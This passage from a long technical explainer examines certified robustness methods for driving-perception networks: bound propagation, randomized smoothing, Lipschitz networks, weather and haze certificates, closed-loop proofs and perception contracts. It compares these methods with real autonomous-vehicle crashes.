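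Certified training makes the proofs easier by including the bounds in the training objective. Simple intervals work better for this than tighter bounds because they make the training problem smoother. De Palma trained networks using these intervals, attacked images and guidance from the first network. These networks averaged 81.6 percent accuracy on clean images and 70.6 percent under attack, both lower than before, but their certified accuracy was 64.4 percent. They therefore withstand every allowed attack on between 64.4 and 70.6 percent of images.

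### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no knowledge of what happens inside the network, so it works with much larger models. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, describe the standard procedure, which relies on a theorem that Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value.
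2. Run the network on each copy and let the most common label win.
3. Use the votes to calculate pA, a lower bound on the probability that the network gives the winning label to a noisy copy.
4. If pA is above 0.5, calculate the certified radius, R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so R is about 1.16. No change with an ℓ2 size below 1.16 can alter the winning label.

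The proof works because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily. If an attacker moves the image a distance d, the winning label's share of the vote can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). In the example, a 99 percent share could drop to 91 percent at a distance of 0.5 and to 63 percent at a distance of 1. At 1.16 it could drop to 50 percent, where another label could win.

A radius of 1.16 covers only small changes to an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image, it comes to 1.16/√150,528, or 0.003 per value, which is about three quarters of one grey level. An attacker could concentrate the change instead, but turning a single black pixel white takes a distance of √3, or 1.73, which is outside the radius.

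The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original network, so a car would have to use the vote while driving. According to Sun and colleagues, an ordinary prediction takes 100 noisy copies of the image. At 10 images a second, that means running the network 1,000 times a second for each camera. Calculating a radius takes far more copies. With 10,000, it took them 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics card. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification almost tenfold by calculating much of the noise's effect from a linear approximation of the network.

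The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the vote can only establish with 99.9 percent confidence that pA is at least about 0.9993. With σ = 0.5, no image can then have a certified radius above 1.6. There is also a chance of up to 1 in 1,000 that the vote overestimated pA and the stated radius is too large. Bound propagation does not have this statistical uncertainty.

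The added noise is part of the method, not a model of camera noise or rain. The guarantee holds for any change inside the ball, random or not. Some other probabilistic methods assume that real disturbances follow a particular distribution, and *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) warns that this is not always true in practice.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

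Another way to obtain certificates is to build a network whose output cannot change quickly as its input changes. If the output f(x) changes by at most K (a Lipschitz constant) per unit of ℓ2 distance between inputs, and the sign of f(x) determines the label, the certified radius is |f(x)|/K. According to the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), this kind of certificate requires no more computation than running the model once.

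Finding a small enough K is difficult. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid limit, but ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, which makes the radius tiny. Hu and colleagues use layers that never increase distances, so K is 1 for the whole network. They trained models with one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million.

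The table compares results from these approaches. Some of the bound propagation results come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and TinyImageNet is a smaller version with 64×64-pixel images in 200 classes.

| Images | Allowed change | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
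|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Bounds (Ladner and colleagues) | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Bounds (Ladner and colleagues) | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | Bounds (Ladner and colleagues) | 41.9% | 28.4% |
| ImageNet at 64×64 | ℓ∞, 1/255 | Bounds (De Palma) | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | Lipschitz (Hu and colleagues) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | Lipschitz (Hu and colleagues) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
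| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | Lipschitz (Hu and colleagues) | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | Smoothing, σ = 0.5 (Sun and colleagues) | 74.4% | 52.4% |

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 figures are not directly comparable. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 size of 1.74, about 12 times the 36/255 in the Lipschitz test. An ℓ2 change of 36/255 spread evenly over the image alters each value by about two thirds of a grey level on CIFAR-10 and by less than a tenth of a grey level on a 224×224 image.

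At an ℓ2 radius of 1 on ImageNet, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as the best Lipschitz network, but it requires thousands of runs per image and has a small chance of error. Lipschitz networks are improving, though. The previous best certified only 14.2 percent of images at this radius.

Smoothing also involves a trade-off between accuracy at small radii and accuracy at large ones. With σ = 0.5, certified accuracy on ImageNet is 34.8 percent at a radius of 1.5 and zero at a radius of 2. Doubling σ raises certified accuracy at a radius of 2 to 24.0 percent but lowers clean accuracy from 74.4 to 56.0 percent. Sun and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off by training a second model to choose the noise level for each image. Their system reached 17.0 percent certified accuracy at a radius of 2 and kept clean accuracy at 74.0 percent, but at radii between 0.5 and 1.5 its certified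 accuracy was slightly lower than with a fixed σ of 0.5.

### The networks that verifiers can handle

Ladner and colleagues report on an annual competition that shows how far bound propagation has scaled to larger networks. In the 2026 competition, 13 tools attempted problems from aircraft control, power grids and image recognition. The largest image classifier had 138 million parameters, but some of its test problems allowed changes to only one pixel. The vision transformers, a more recent type of network, had only two or three layers and correctly classified about 60 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images. Their test allowed changes of 1/255.

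Two of the benchmarks are closely related to driving. One uses three traffic sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, which take images of 30×30 to 64×64 pixels. The most accurate classifies 96.5 percent of German signs correctly. Each network is tested on three images at five radii, which makes 45 problems, and verifiers have up to eight minutes for each.

The other is a smaller version of the object detector YOLOv2 that takes 52×52-pixel images. A two-megapixel camera image has about 740 times as many pixels. The verifier has to prove that at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence after any allowed change. Such a proof would rule out an attack that makes a car vanish from the output, but not one that adds a phantom car beside it.

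A third benchmark tests small classifiers of indoor objects against camera movements instead of free changes to pixels. The movements are, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or a 4,000th of a degree. A car at 65 miles per hour travels a hundredth of a millimetre in about a third of a microsecond.

Even networks trained for certification can take too long to verify. The strongest tool, α,β-CROWN, timed out on 5 percent of 60,000 verification problems for six such classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. For one of the classifiers, it timed out on 14 percent.

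Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample, although α,β-CROWN did so only once. Rounding is another problem because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't use. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

### Detection and segmentation

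A driving system needs to know where a car is as well as what it is, so a certificate for a detector has to limit how far the bounding box can move. Median smoothing, which *LipSSD* (2026) reviews, runs the detector on many noisy copies of the image and takes the median of each box coordinate. If an attack stays within a set size limit, each median can shift only as far as certain percentiles of the original noisy results, which are calculated from the normal distribution of the noise.

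With σ = 0.5 and an allowed ℓ2 change of 0.25, for example, the median must stay between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original noisy results. If those percentiles put the left edge of a car at pixels 412 and 431, no allowed attack can move the edge outside that range. The range would be narrow if noise barely moved the detector's boxes, but too wide to be useful if noise moved them a lot.

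Other researchers use bound propagation to find the smallest possible overlap between the predicted box and the true one. *LipSSD* notes that this is not yet possible for large detectors and datasets, and that median smoothing is hard to use when detection must be fast. *LipSSD* makes detectors more resistant to attacks but does not certify them.

Segmentation needs a certificate for every pixel. If each certificate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a street image with two million pixels could contain about 2,000 false certificates. A guarantee for the whole image therefore needs much stricter statistics or has to allow for some wrong pixels.

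*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses Lipschitz networks instead of smoothing, and its training method lets developers choose how much accuracy to give up for stronger certificates. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) gives probabilistic guarantees for segmentation because exact verification would take too much computation.

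### Control policies and whole drives

Driving is a series of decisions, and each one affects what the cameras record next. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues described this kind of attack as a state-adversarial decision process. At each step t, the world is in a true state sₜ, but the attacker adds a disturbance δₜ to what the control policy π receives:

aₜ = π(sₜ + δₜ), with ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε

The action aₜ then changes the true state. If an attacker makes a car 50 metres away appear to be 60 metres away, the policy may brake later, but the car is still 50 metres away. Zhang and colleagues certified individual decisions. *CROP* was the first work to also certify the total reward, the score a policy collects over a whole run.

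For a single decision, Wu and colleagues smooth the policy's estimate of how much reward each action will bring. If q₁ and q₂ are the smoothed estimates for the best and second-best actions, on a scale from 0 to 1, the certified radius is:

r = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

If braking scores 0.8, continuing scores 0.6 and σ is 0.5, the radius is 0.15. The policy will brake no matter what the attacker does within that distance.

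The certificate does not show that braking was the right decision. The radius also differs from step to step, and one step with a radius below ε can be enough for the attacker to change an action. The car then reaches positions it did not reach in the original run, so the later certificates from that run no longer apply.

Wu and colleagues search through every run that an attacker could cause. If two actions are possible at each of 20 steps, there are about a million runs, so the search relies on shortcuts. The search guarantees a minimum reward, but only if the same action in the same state always has the same result. In traffic, other drivers and pedestrians make that assumption unrealistic.

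They also have a probabilistic method, which adds noise throughout the run and treats all the disturbances as one large change, whose size can reach ε√H after H steps. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.5, the limit ε on each disturbance is 0.01, and the policy makes 10 decisions a second. After one minute, the median reward under attack is at least as high as the 31st percentile of noisy runs without an attack. After ten minutes, the guarantee drops to the 6th percentile, so it gives little information about a typical long drive.

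The experiments covered nine training methods on two Atari games, a pole-balancing task and a simple highway simulation. Some policies did equally well under actual attacks but had very different certificates. In Pong, the search could guarantee a reward above zero only for a small range of attack sizes.

Later work has changed what the certificate guarantees. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies to enlarge the radius within which the expected reward stays above a chosen threshold. However, a high expected reward can still allow rare disasters. If a safe trip earns 1 and a crash earns 0, a certified expected reward of 0.99 allows one crash in 100 trips. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) instead certifies an exponential utility, which can give bad outcomes more weight.

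### Proving that a car will stop

Closed-loop verification checks directly whether a vehicle can reach an unsafe state. For example, a car might start 40 to 41 metres from an obstacle, travelling at 9 to 10 metres per second. The verifier calculates every image the camera could produce from those positions, every braking command the controller could give in response, and every position and speed that could follow. It repeats this until the car has stopped. If none of the possible positions touches the obstacle, the car cannot hit it from any of those starting positions and speeds.

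No simple formula turns a car's position into a camera image, so researchers train a second network to do it. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses this approach for a braking system in the driving simulator CARLA and for three simple control tasks. The method computes ranges of possible values, which tend to widen at every step, so it splits them into smaller pieces to keep them useful.

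The same position can produce different images if the lighting or background varies, so *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) allows for a range of images from each position. It divides the starting states into cells and first searches each cell for a run that ends in an unsafe state. If it finds none, the cell remains unresolved until the calculated ranges prove it safe.

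These proofs are much closer to what a driver cares about than a certificate for one label, but they depend on the network that generates the images. If a real camera produces an image that the network cannot generate, the proof does not apply. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) instead generate the images with explicit geometric changes. They argue that ℓp limits on pixels fail to capture the structure of many real-world effects, which can alter a whole image through a few underlying variables.

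## How the recorded failures differ from certified perturbations

Most certificates guarantee that a model will still label a clear image correctly after small changes to its pixels. The crashes and recalls described earlier rarely fit that pattern. Some involved changes far larger than any certificate covers, and in others the software misused good sensor data.

### How far fog moves a pixel

Suppose a dark car stands 50 metres away in fog, with a visibility of 100 metres. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the car has a brightness of 0.2 and the fog 0.8. The standard fog model gives the car's brightness in the image:

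β = 3/100 = 0.03 per metre

t = exp(−0.03 × 50) = 0.22

I' = 0.2 × 0.22 + 0.8 × (1 − 0.22) = 0.67

The fog has changed the car's pixels by 0.47, about 15 times 8/255 (0.031), a common limit in certification and adversarial testing. In this fog, a dark car is outside the ℓ∞ ball at a distance of only 2 metres. For a car 50 metres away, the change stays within the limit only if visibility is about 2.8 kilometres or more, and meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1 kilometre.

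The change caused by fog would also be much larger than the certified perturbations when measured in the ℓ2 norm. If the car filled 1 percent of a 224×224 image and the fog changed nothing else, the change would have an ℓ2 size of about 18. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), which introduced the standard smoothing procedure, reached 49 percent certified accuracy on ImageNet for changes with an ℓ2 size below 0.5.

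Enlarging the ball does not solve the problem. If a photograph of a road with a dark car on it and another of the same road without the car differ by at most 0.94 at every pixel, the image halfway between them lies within 0.47 of both. Certifying both photographs at radius 0.47 would require the model to answer both "car" and "no car" for that halfway image. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) adds that a ball large enough to contain a night-time image also contains images that no camera could produce.

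A small change on the road can cause a large change in the image. In simulations for *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), slightly changing the sun's height greatly affected how well the software perceived a stop sign with altered colours and texture.

### When the answer is no longer in the image

A certificate guarantees that the output stays the same when the image is perturbed, which is desirable only if the image still contains enough information to determine the correct output. Where low sun saturates the image, a lane with a white van in it may look the same as an empty one. If the two images are identical, a model gives the same answer for both and must be wrong in one case, however its developers trained or certified it.

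Dense fog has the same effect more gradually. In the example above, the difference in brightness between the car and the fog is 0.6t. It falls below one grey level at about 168 metres, but image noise hides the car well before that distance.

When the camera image turns white, the correct output is "cannot see", followed by a warning or a lower speed. A model that kept labeling the road as clear would be stable but dangerous. Randomized smoothing might not expose this problem. It gives no certified radius if the labels for noisy copies of an image disagree too much, but the network might label every noisy copy of a white image as a clear road.

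A more useful guarantee would cover degradation detection, for example by ensuring that the system raises an alarm for every image in which glare or fog hides the road within stopping distance. To prove this, engineers would first have to define that set of images mathematically, which is much harder than defining an ℓp ball.

### Errors that share a cause

Certified accuracy measures performance on single images, but a car usually crashes after a run of errors. Suppose a detector misses another car in one frame out of ten, and the system fails to brake only if the detector misses it in 20 frames in a row, or two seconds at 10 frames a second. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing it in all 20 frames is 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰.

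Now suppose that low sun also blinds the camera throughout one in every 1,000 two-second periods. All 20 frames then fail, so the probability of missing the car in every frame rises to about 1 in 1,000. The share of missed frames rises only from 10 to 10.09 percent, but the detector is now 10¹⁷ times as likely to miss the car for the full two seconds.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent of each other. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) predicts that overestimates of distance close together in time will be positively correlated. *The missing link* (2021), a method for arguing that a perception component is safe, therefore lets the link between single-frame errors and dangerous sequences vary with conditions such as precipitation. In its example, a system repeatedly gets the position of an oncoming car wrong, misjudges the car's speed and makes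 a dangerous left turn.

Sensors can share causes of failure too. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the driver assistance supplier Mobileye, calculates that developers would need more than a billion hours of driving to validate a sensing system directly. It reduces this number by assuming that errors in different sensors are approximately independent. If two independent systems each failed in one hour out of 32,000, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The assumption is reasonable for cameras and radar in low sun, which mainly affects the cameras, but poor for cameras and lidar in fog, which degrades both.

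### Good data and wrong decisions

In the Tempe crash, a classifier with more stable labels might have kept the software from discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions. But the data changed because she was walking and the car was approaching, not because something had disturbed a clean input. Those changes were far larger than a certified perturbation of a few grey levels.

A certificate fits the San Antonio flood even less well, because floodwater changes how the car should drive, not only the pixels its camera records. If engineers included floodwater among the changes that a driving model should ignore, a successful proof would guarantee that the car drives into the water. They need a guarantee that the car stops whenever its software classifies the water as too risky to cross. Once engineers have thought of such a rule and chosen a threshold, ordinary software tests can check much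 of it.

The trailer crash in Williston raises a similar problem. Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise crossing trucks in any light, so there was no correct output for a certificate to preserve.

### Does training against attacks help in fog?

A network that withstands the worst small changes might also perform better under large natural ones. Researchers have mostly studied this with adversarial training, in which a network is trained on attacked images. This training makes networks more resistant to attacks but does not provide a certificate.

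*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compares the two kinds of training on CIFAR-10 photographs with simulated corruptions. The table gives some of its results, averaged over five levels of severity.

| Corruption | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% |
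| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% |
| Snow | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% |

Adversarial training helped against noise and blur but made the network much worse in fog. Its lower accuracy on clean images explains only part of this, because the adversarially trained network fell 14.6 points from its clean score in fog, while the ordinary one fell 6.3. The result for contrast is less clear, because the adversarially trained network fell less from its clean score than the ordinary one did. But in an earlier experiment cited by Yin and colleagues, adversarial training cut accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.7 to 55.3 percent.

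The ordinary network's 90 percent in fog also shows that a large change to the pixels does not necessarily make an image difficult for a network. Fog alters many pixels in a similar way, so the network can often still recognise what remains.

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by spatial frequency, or how quickly a change varies across the image. Noise differs from one pixel to the next, while fog and contrast changes affect broad areas. Adversarial training teaches a network to rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, which fog disrupts. This explanation is incomplete, because training a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog lowered its accuracy in the most severe fog from 74.3 to 46.3 percent.

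Later studies disagree more about how adversarial training affects average accuracy under corruption than about how it affects accuracy in fog. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that ℓ∞ adversarial training could make networks much less robust on ImageNet-C, especially to fog and contrast changes. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, showed that the effect depends on the size of the attacks used in training. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 1/255 raised average accuracy under corruption from about 74.6 to 82.7 percent, while the usual 8/255 gave 73.8 percent. Accuracy in fog and under contrast changes still got worse. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, even the best ℓ∞ limit raised average accuracy only from 47.5 to 47.7 percent.

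*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested traffic sign classifiers. In the most severe rain, adversarial training at 8/255 produced 54.0 percent accuracy, compared with 57.9 percent for ordinary training. The best classifier trained on weather effects that a generative model had learned from examples reached 70.2 percent. It was trained on milder rain than the test used, and it beat every version trained on the most severe rain.

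*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) is more favourable to adversarial training. Its method adds adversarial noise to the camera images and between the parts of a driving model. The paper reports gains under contrast changes, frost and snow, but did not test fog. On clean images, the training raised the average path error of one model, UniAD, from 1.08 to 1.28 metres.

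*Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) seems to contradict the results on fog. Across 6,466 network designs, accuracy under attack had a rank correlation of about 0.92 with accuracy in severe simulated fog. But all these networks were adversarially trained, so the study compares designs, not training methods. The correlation may exist because some designs are better in general.

Certified models can also become less robust in bad weather. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) calculated smoothing certificates around corrupted images, counting the radius as zero if the label was wrong. For a group of corruptions that included fog, frost, snow and changes in brightness and contrast, the average radius fell by up to about half at the highest severity. Other networks remained accurate on the same images, so the images still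 contained enough information to classify them correctly. A car can therefore calculate a certificate in fog, but its radius is likely to be smaller than in clear weather.

### Haze and contrast as measurable settings

Certificates do not have to use pixel distances. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, describe haze by a single number ε between 0 and 1:

x' = (1 − ε)x + εC

Here C is the colour of the haze. This is the fog model with ε in place of 1 − t, except that ε is the same for every pixel, whatever the distance. The verifier only has to check a line of images, from the clear original to solid haze, instead of a ball with thousands of dimensions. A proof for ε up to 0.4, for example, guarantees the correct label at every haze level up to 0.4.

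The team verified two small speed sign classifiers on 30 images. On one image, both classifiers had the same ℓ∞ limit of 0.002, about half a grey level, but one withstood haze up to 0.45 and the other only up to 0.23. If the sign were 50 metres away, those haze limits would correspond to visibilities of about 250 and 590 metres.

The guarantee applies to real haze only if the haze is uniform and has the chosen colour. Uniformity is a reasonable assumption for a flat sign, because all of it is at about the same distance, but not for a road with near and distant cars. The two verified classifiers were only 82 and 85 percent accurate on clear images. Paterson and colleagues tested more accurate classifiers in haze but did not formally verify them.

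Smoothing can provide similar guarantees for larger networks. *General Lipschitz* (2023) reached 68 percent certified accuracy on a sample of ImageNet images for contrast factors between 0.6 and 1.4. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a car's contrast drops to 60 percent at 17 metres, so this range would cover only nearby cars. Certified accuracy was much lower, at 9 percent, for contrast factors between 0.8 and 1.2 combined with shifts of up to 25 pixels.

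Ghalan and colleagues certified steering instead of labels. In the simulator CARLA, they rendered the same views in clear conditions, in fog, at night and with low sun, then blended each clear image with its degraded version in every proportion. For small networks steering a car at 20 mph, a verifier calculated limits on the average steering error that any blend could cause along the route. The researchers estimated that an error of 0.84 degrees lasting 1.85 seconds would take the car out of its lane.

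On a simulated highway, the verifier's verdicts matched the driving results in all six cases with degraded images. On a road with tighter corners, they matched in four of six. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane, but the verifier had found patterns of fog or darkness, varying from place to place, that would push the average steering error beyond the limit.

On the second road, the network trained only on clear images had an error of 0.69 times the limit in full-strength fog and 1.01 times the limit in a blend with 41 percent fog. The car left its lane in full-strength fog, so the larger error in the weaker blend can't be the direct cause, although Ghalan and colleagues use it to explain the departure.

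Blending a clear image with a foggy one also differs from simulating thinner fog. If full-strength fog leaves a distant car with 5 percent of its contrast, an equal blend with the clear image leaves 52.5 percent, whereas fog half as dense would leave 22 percent. The proof covers only the blends, so Ghalan and colleagues have to assume that real intermediate conditions affect steering in a similar way.

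They first tried the standard fog formula. It reproduced the simulator's images reasonably well, but the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the simulator's own fog. A fog model can therefore look realistic and still be a poor test of a driving system. In their "low sun" condition, the road is in shadow, but the sun does not shine into the camera. They leave glare, rain, snow and dust to future work.

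### Weather learned by generative models

A generative model can learn image changes that no simple formula describes. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) trained one to turn a clear image into many foggy versions, controlled by a list of numbers z. They connected it to a classifier and used a verifier to try to prove that the label stayed correct for every z up to a size δ.

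On CIFAR-10, the verifier certified 84 of 100 images in fog at δ = 0.1, 64 at 0.2 and 11 at 0.5. For brightness changes, it certified 86 at 0.5. The verifier stopped after 20 minutes, so the classifier may still be right about an image that has no certificate.

The guarantee covers every image that the generator can produce within the limit. It extends to real fog only if the generator can reproduce it, and this generator was trained on computer-generated fog. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the proof's value depends on the quality of the generator. The limit δ also has no physical unit, and its effect varies between images, so engineers cannot simply convert δ = 0.2 into a visibility in metres.

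*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to an aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera on its wing. A generator turns the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for other visual variation, into an 8×16-pixel image. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a network with only four inputs, which is small enough to verify.

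The proof divides the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and calculates where the aircraft could go from each. It guarantees that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. It also guarantees that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error under 10 degrees reaches the area near the centre within 16 seconds.

These guarantees assume that the generator can produce every image the camera might capture. Katz and colleagues checked this by measuring the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. But all the training images came from a flight simulator and showed the same 200-metre stretch of runway, so a generator can match every one of them and still be unable to produce an image of a runway in fog. The team left other weather and times of day to future work.

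Later work has improved the calculations. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) verifies several control steps together, so it can prove safety in some taxiing cases where the earlier method could not. It also applies the approach to a braking system. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides a taxiing run into periods with different lighting, because the perception network performs very differently in bright and dark conditions.

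### Perception contracts

A perception contract limits the error in what the software perceives, such as the distance to the car ahead, instead of limiting changes to the image. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a set M(x) of the estimates that perception may return when the true state is x. The contract has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: for every safe state x and every condition e that the contract covers, the actual estimate h(x, e) is in M(x).
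- Correctness: if the controller acts on any estimate in M(x), the vehicle remains in a safe state.

For example, when the true gap to the car ahead is 50 metres, a contract might allow estimates of 45 to 55 metres in clear air and 30 to 70 metres in fog. The controller must then keep the car safe even if it receives an estimate of 70 metres.

Engineers can prove correctness if they have a good model of the vehicle and its controller. They usually can't prove conformance, because perception depends on the weather in complex ways, so they check it on data. They therefore assume that errors on the road stay within the limits found in those data. They can test this assumption directly by comparing estimates with measured distances.

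Miao and colleagues also use contracts in reverse while the car is driving. Their software works out which true states are possible given each estimate, then acts on the most dangerous one. They tested this in 45 simulated cruise control scenarios in which the original system had violated a safety rule. The correction kept the car safe in 33 and added an average of 2.8 percent to the time taken. They attribute the other 12 failures to errors outside the range the software had learned.

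Perception contracts can show the conditions in which a safety guarantee no longer holds. *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (2022) calculated contracts for five levels of simulated fog. The error limit grew faster with distance in denser fog, and in the densest fog it was too large for the safety proof to hold. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) automatically searches for the environmental conditions in which it can guarantee the safety of a vision-based landing system. A car's operational design domain could use the same kind of limit, but the car would also have to detect when the fog had become too dense.

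### Certificates as one component

Researchers who work on ℓp certificates can reply that the certificates were never meant to cover weather and can be useful even if they don't. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that increasing a network's resistance to ℓ2 attacks also provably increases its resistance to random noise. Researchers lack the mathematical description of most natural corruptions that a similar proof would require.

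This reply is fair as long as obtaining the certificate does not make the rest of the system worse. Certified training often lowers accuracy on clean images, and the experiments with adversarial training suggest that making a network resistant to attacks can reduce its accuracy in fog. A developer might accept lower accuracy in a traffic sign classifier, which is an obvious target for stickers, but not in the network that detects stopped cars.

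None of the failures in the table below involved a known attack, and an ℓp certificate probably would not have prevented any of them. For each failure, the table lists the certificate or other proof that comes closest to covering it.

| Failure | Closest certificate or proof | What it would also have required |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD in sun glare, Rimrock | Proof that an alarm sounds when glare blinds the cameras | A definition of blinding glare, and an alert early enough for the driver to stop |
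| Tesla FSD in fog or dust | Haze certificate or perception contract | A realistic fog or dust model, and a limit on how dense it may be |
| Tesla Autopilot and crossing trucks, Williston and Delray Beach | None for the original design | Software that reliably detects crossing trucks |
| Ford BlueCruise and a stopped car, Philadelphia | Certificate for a range of darkness levels | Correct detection to begin with, and braking for stationary cars at highway speed |
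| Ford BlueCruise and a stopped car, San Antonio | Unknown, because the sensor data are missing | – |
| Uber and a pedestrian, Tempe | Closed-loop proof covering tracking, prediction and braking | A scenario with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk |
| Cruise and a pedestrian under the car, San Francisco | Proof that the car stays still after hitting a person | Reliable detection of what the car has hit |
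| Waymo and a flooded road, San Antonio | Proof that the car stops for water it considers too risky | A threshold for risk, and reliable detection of water |
| Waymo and a towed pickup, Phoenix | Closed-loop proof covering prediction | A scenario with a vehicle that does not move in the direction it points |
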